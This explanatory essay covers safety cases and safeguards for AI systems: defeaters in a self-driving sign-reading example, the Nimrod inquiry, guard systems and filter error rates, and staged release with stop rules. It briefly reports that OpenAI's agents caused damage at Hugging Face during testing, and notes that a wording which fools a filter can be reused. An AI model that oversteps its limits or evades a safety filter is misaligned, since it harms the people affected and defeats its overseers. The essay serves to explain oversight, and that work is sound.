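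The test score supports only the claim in the second row. It is the strongest evidence in the table, since it puts the true error rate below 2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Even if the manufacturer could be 95 per cent sure of each of the six claims, and the doubts were independent, the chance that all six hold would be only 74 per cent.

The third column matters most. Temporary signs at roadworks look unusual, so the camera is more likely to misread them, and they are missing from the map. Suppose half of the dangerous misreadings happen there and the map check catches none of those. The check then lets through 60 per cent of all dangerous misreadings instead of 20. The camera can now misread at most 0.8 per cent of signs if the car is to pass, so the car fails even though its test scores haven't changed. Switching the function off at roadworks or finding another safeguard would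 be a better use of the manufacturer's money than another 3,000 pictures.

Engineers call such an objection a defeater. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby that includes defeaters in the safety case, so that a reader can see which doubts the engineers considered. An objection like the roadworks will only be included if somebody thinks of it.

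### Criticism of safety cases

In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the document was full of errors and that a careful one would have exposed the danger. The people who wrote and checked it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

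Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected more generally in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She wanted engineers to try to show that it is unsafe instead. Recording defeaters partly does this, but the manufacturer's staff still have little reason to find one that would invalidate the case. An independent reviewer with the power to reject the case has more reason to look for one.

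In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases as a condition for continuing to train a model. These would need different evidence from a safety case made before release, because the finished model doesn't exist yet. The developer can test the half-trained model and the barriers around it, and argue that the barriers will contain whatever the next stage of training produces. That argument relies partly on a forecast of what the model will learn, which is weaker evidence than a test of what it can do. But a model can cause damage while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's own agents did at Hugging Face, so a case made only before release would come too late. How much the proposal would restrain a developer depends on who has the authority to reject the case.

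### Guards around the model

The map check is an example of a guard, a simpler system that limits what the main one can do. If engineers can state the guard's rule exactly, they can verify the guard by ordinary methods, however unpredictable the model is. One danger that *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* examines is a late answer from a language model that helps to steer a car. A timer could partly address this by making the car ignore the model and switch to a conventional program if no answer arrives within a fifth of a second. Engineers can easily prove that the timer works, but it doesn't protect against a wrong answer that arrives on time.

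Nobody can write an exact rule for conversation, so the guard is usually another learned model, which has its own error rate. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer in one conversation in 1,000 and a filter catches 99 per cent of harmful answers. A harmful answer then gets through in one conversation in 100,000. But the 99 per cent is an average over the harmful answers in the test, and somebody who finds a wording that fools the filter can use it every time.

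Safeguards also cause problems when they raise false alarms. A filter that wrongly blocks one in 1,000 harmless conversations would block 10,000 a day on a service that handles ten million a day. In a car, a false alarm may be more dangerous than a missed detection, since a vehicle that stops for a sign that isn't there risks being hit from behind.

### Release in stages

A developer can also start with few users, monitor the results, and commit in advance to stopping if they reach a stated limit. Suppose the carmaker starts with 100 cars that each drive ten hours a day. Together they pass 20,000 signs daily and, at the tested error rate, misread about 300. The carmaker might commit to stopping if they misread 360 in a day, which would almost never happen by chance at that rate. If a software update raised the error rate to 2.5 per cent, the cars would misread about 500 signs a day, and the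 carmaker would know by the evening. This requires some way to check the readings, such as comparing what different cars read at the same place.

The limit allows one injury per 10 million hours of driving, which would take the 100 cars 27 years. Injuries would therefore be useless as a signal in the first stage, so this stage does very little to test the estimates that link misread signs to injuries.

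For harms that build up slowly, there may be no single event to trigger a stop rule. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule that stopped the service whenever such users existed would shut it down permanently. Gomez and colleagues suggest following the example of banks, which tolerate a certain level of fraud and act when losses exceed it. This approach would catch a new version that increased the share of users at risk. But it treats the present level as normal, and OpenAI's estimate doesn't show how many of the 500,000 would have been just as ill without a chatbot.

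A stop rule works only if the developer can still stop the release. Once it has published a model for anyone to download, there are no later stages to halt.
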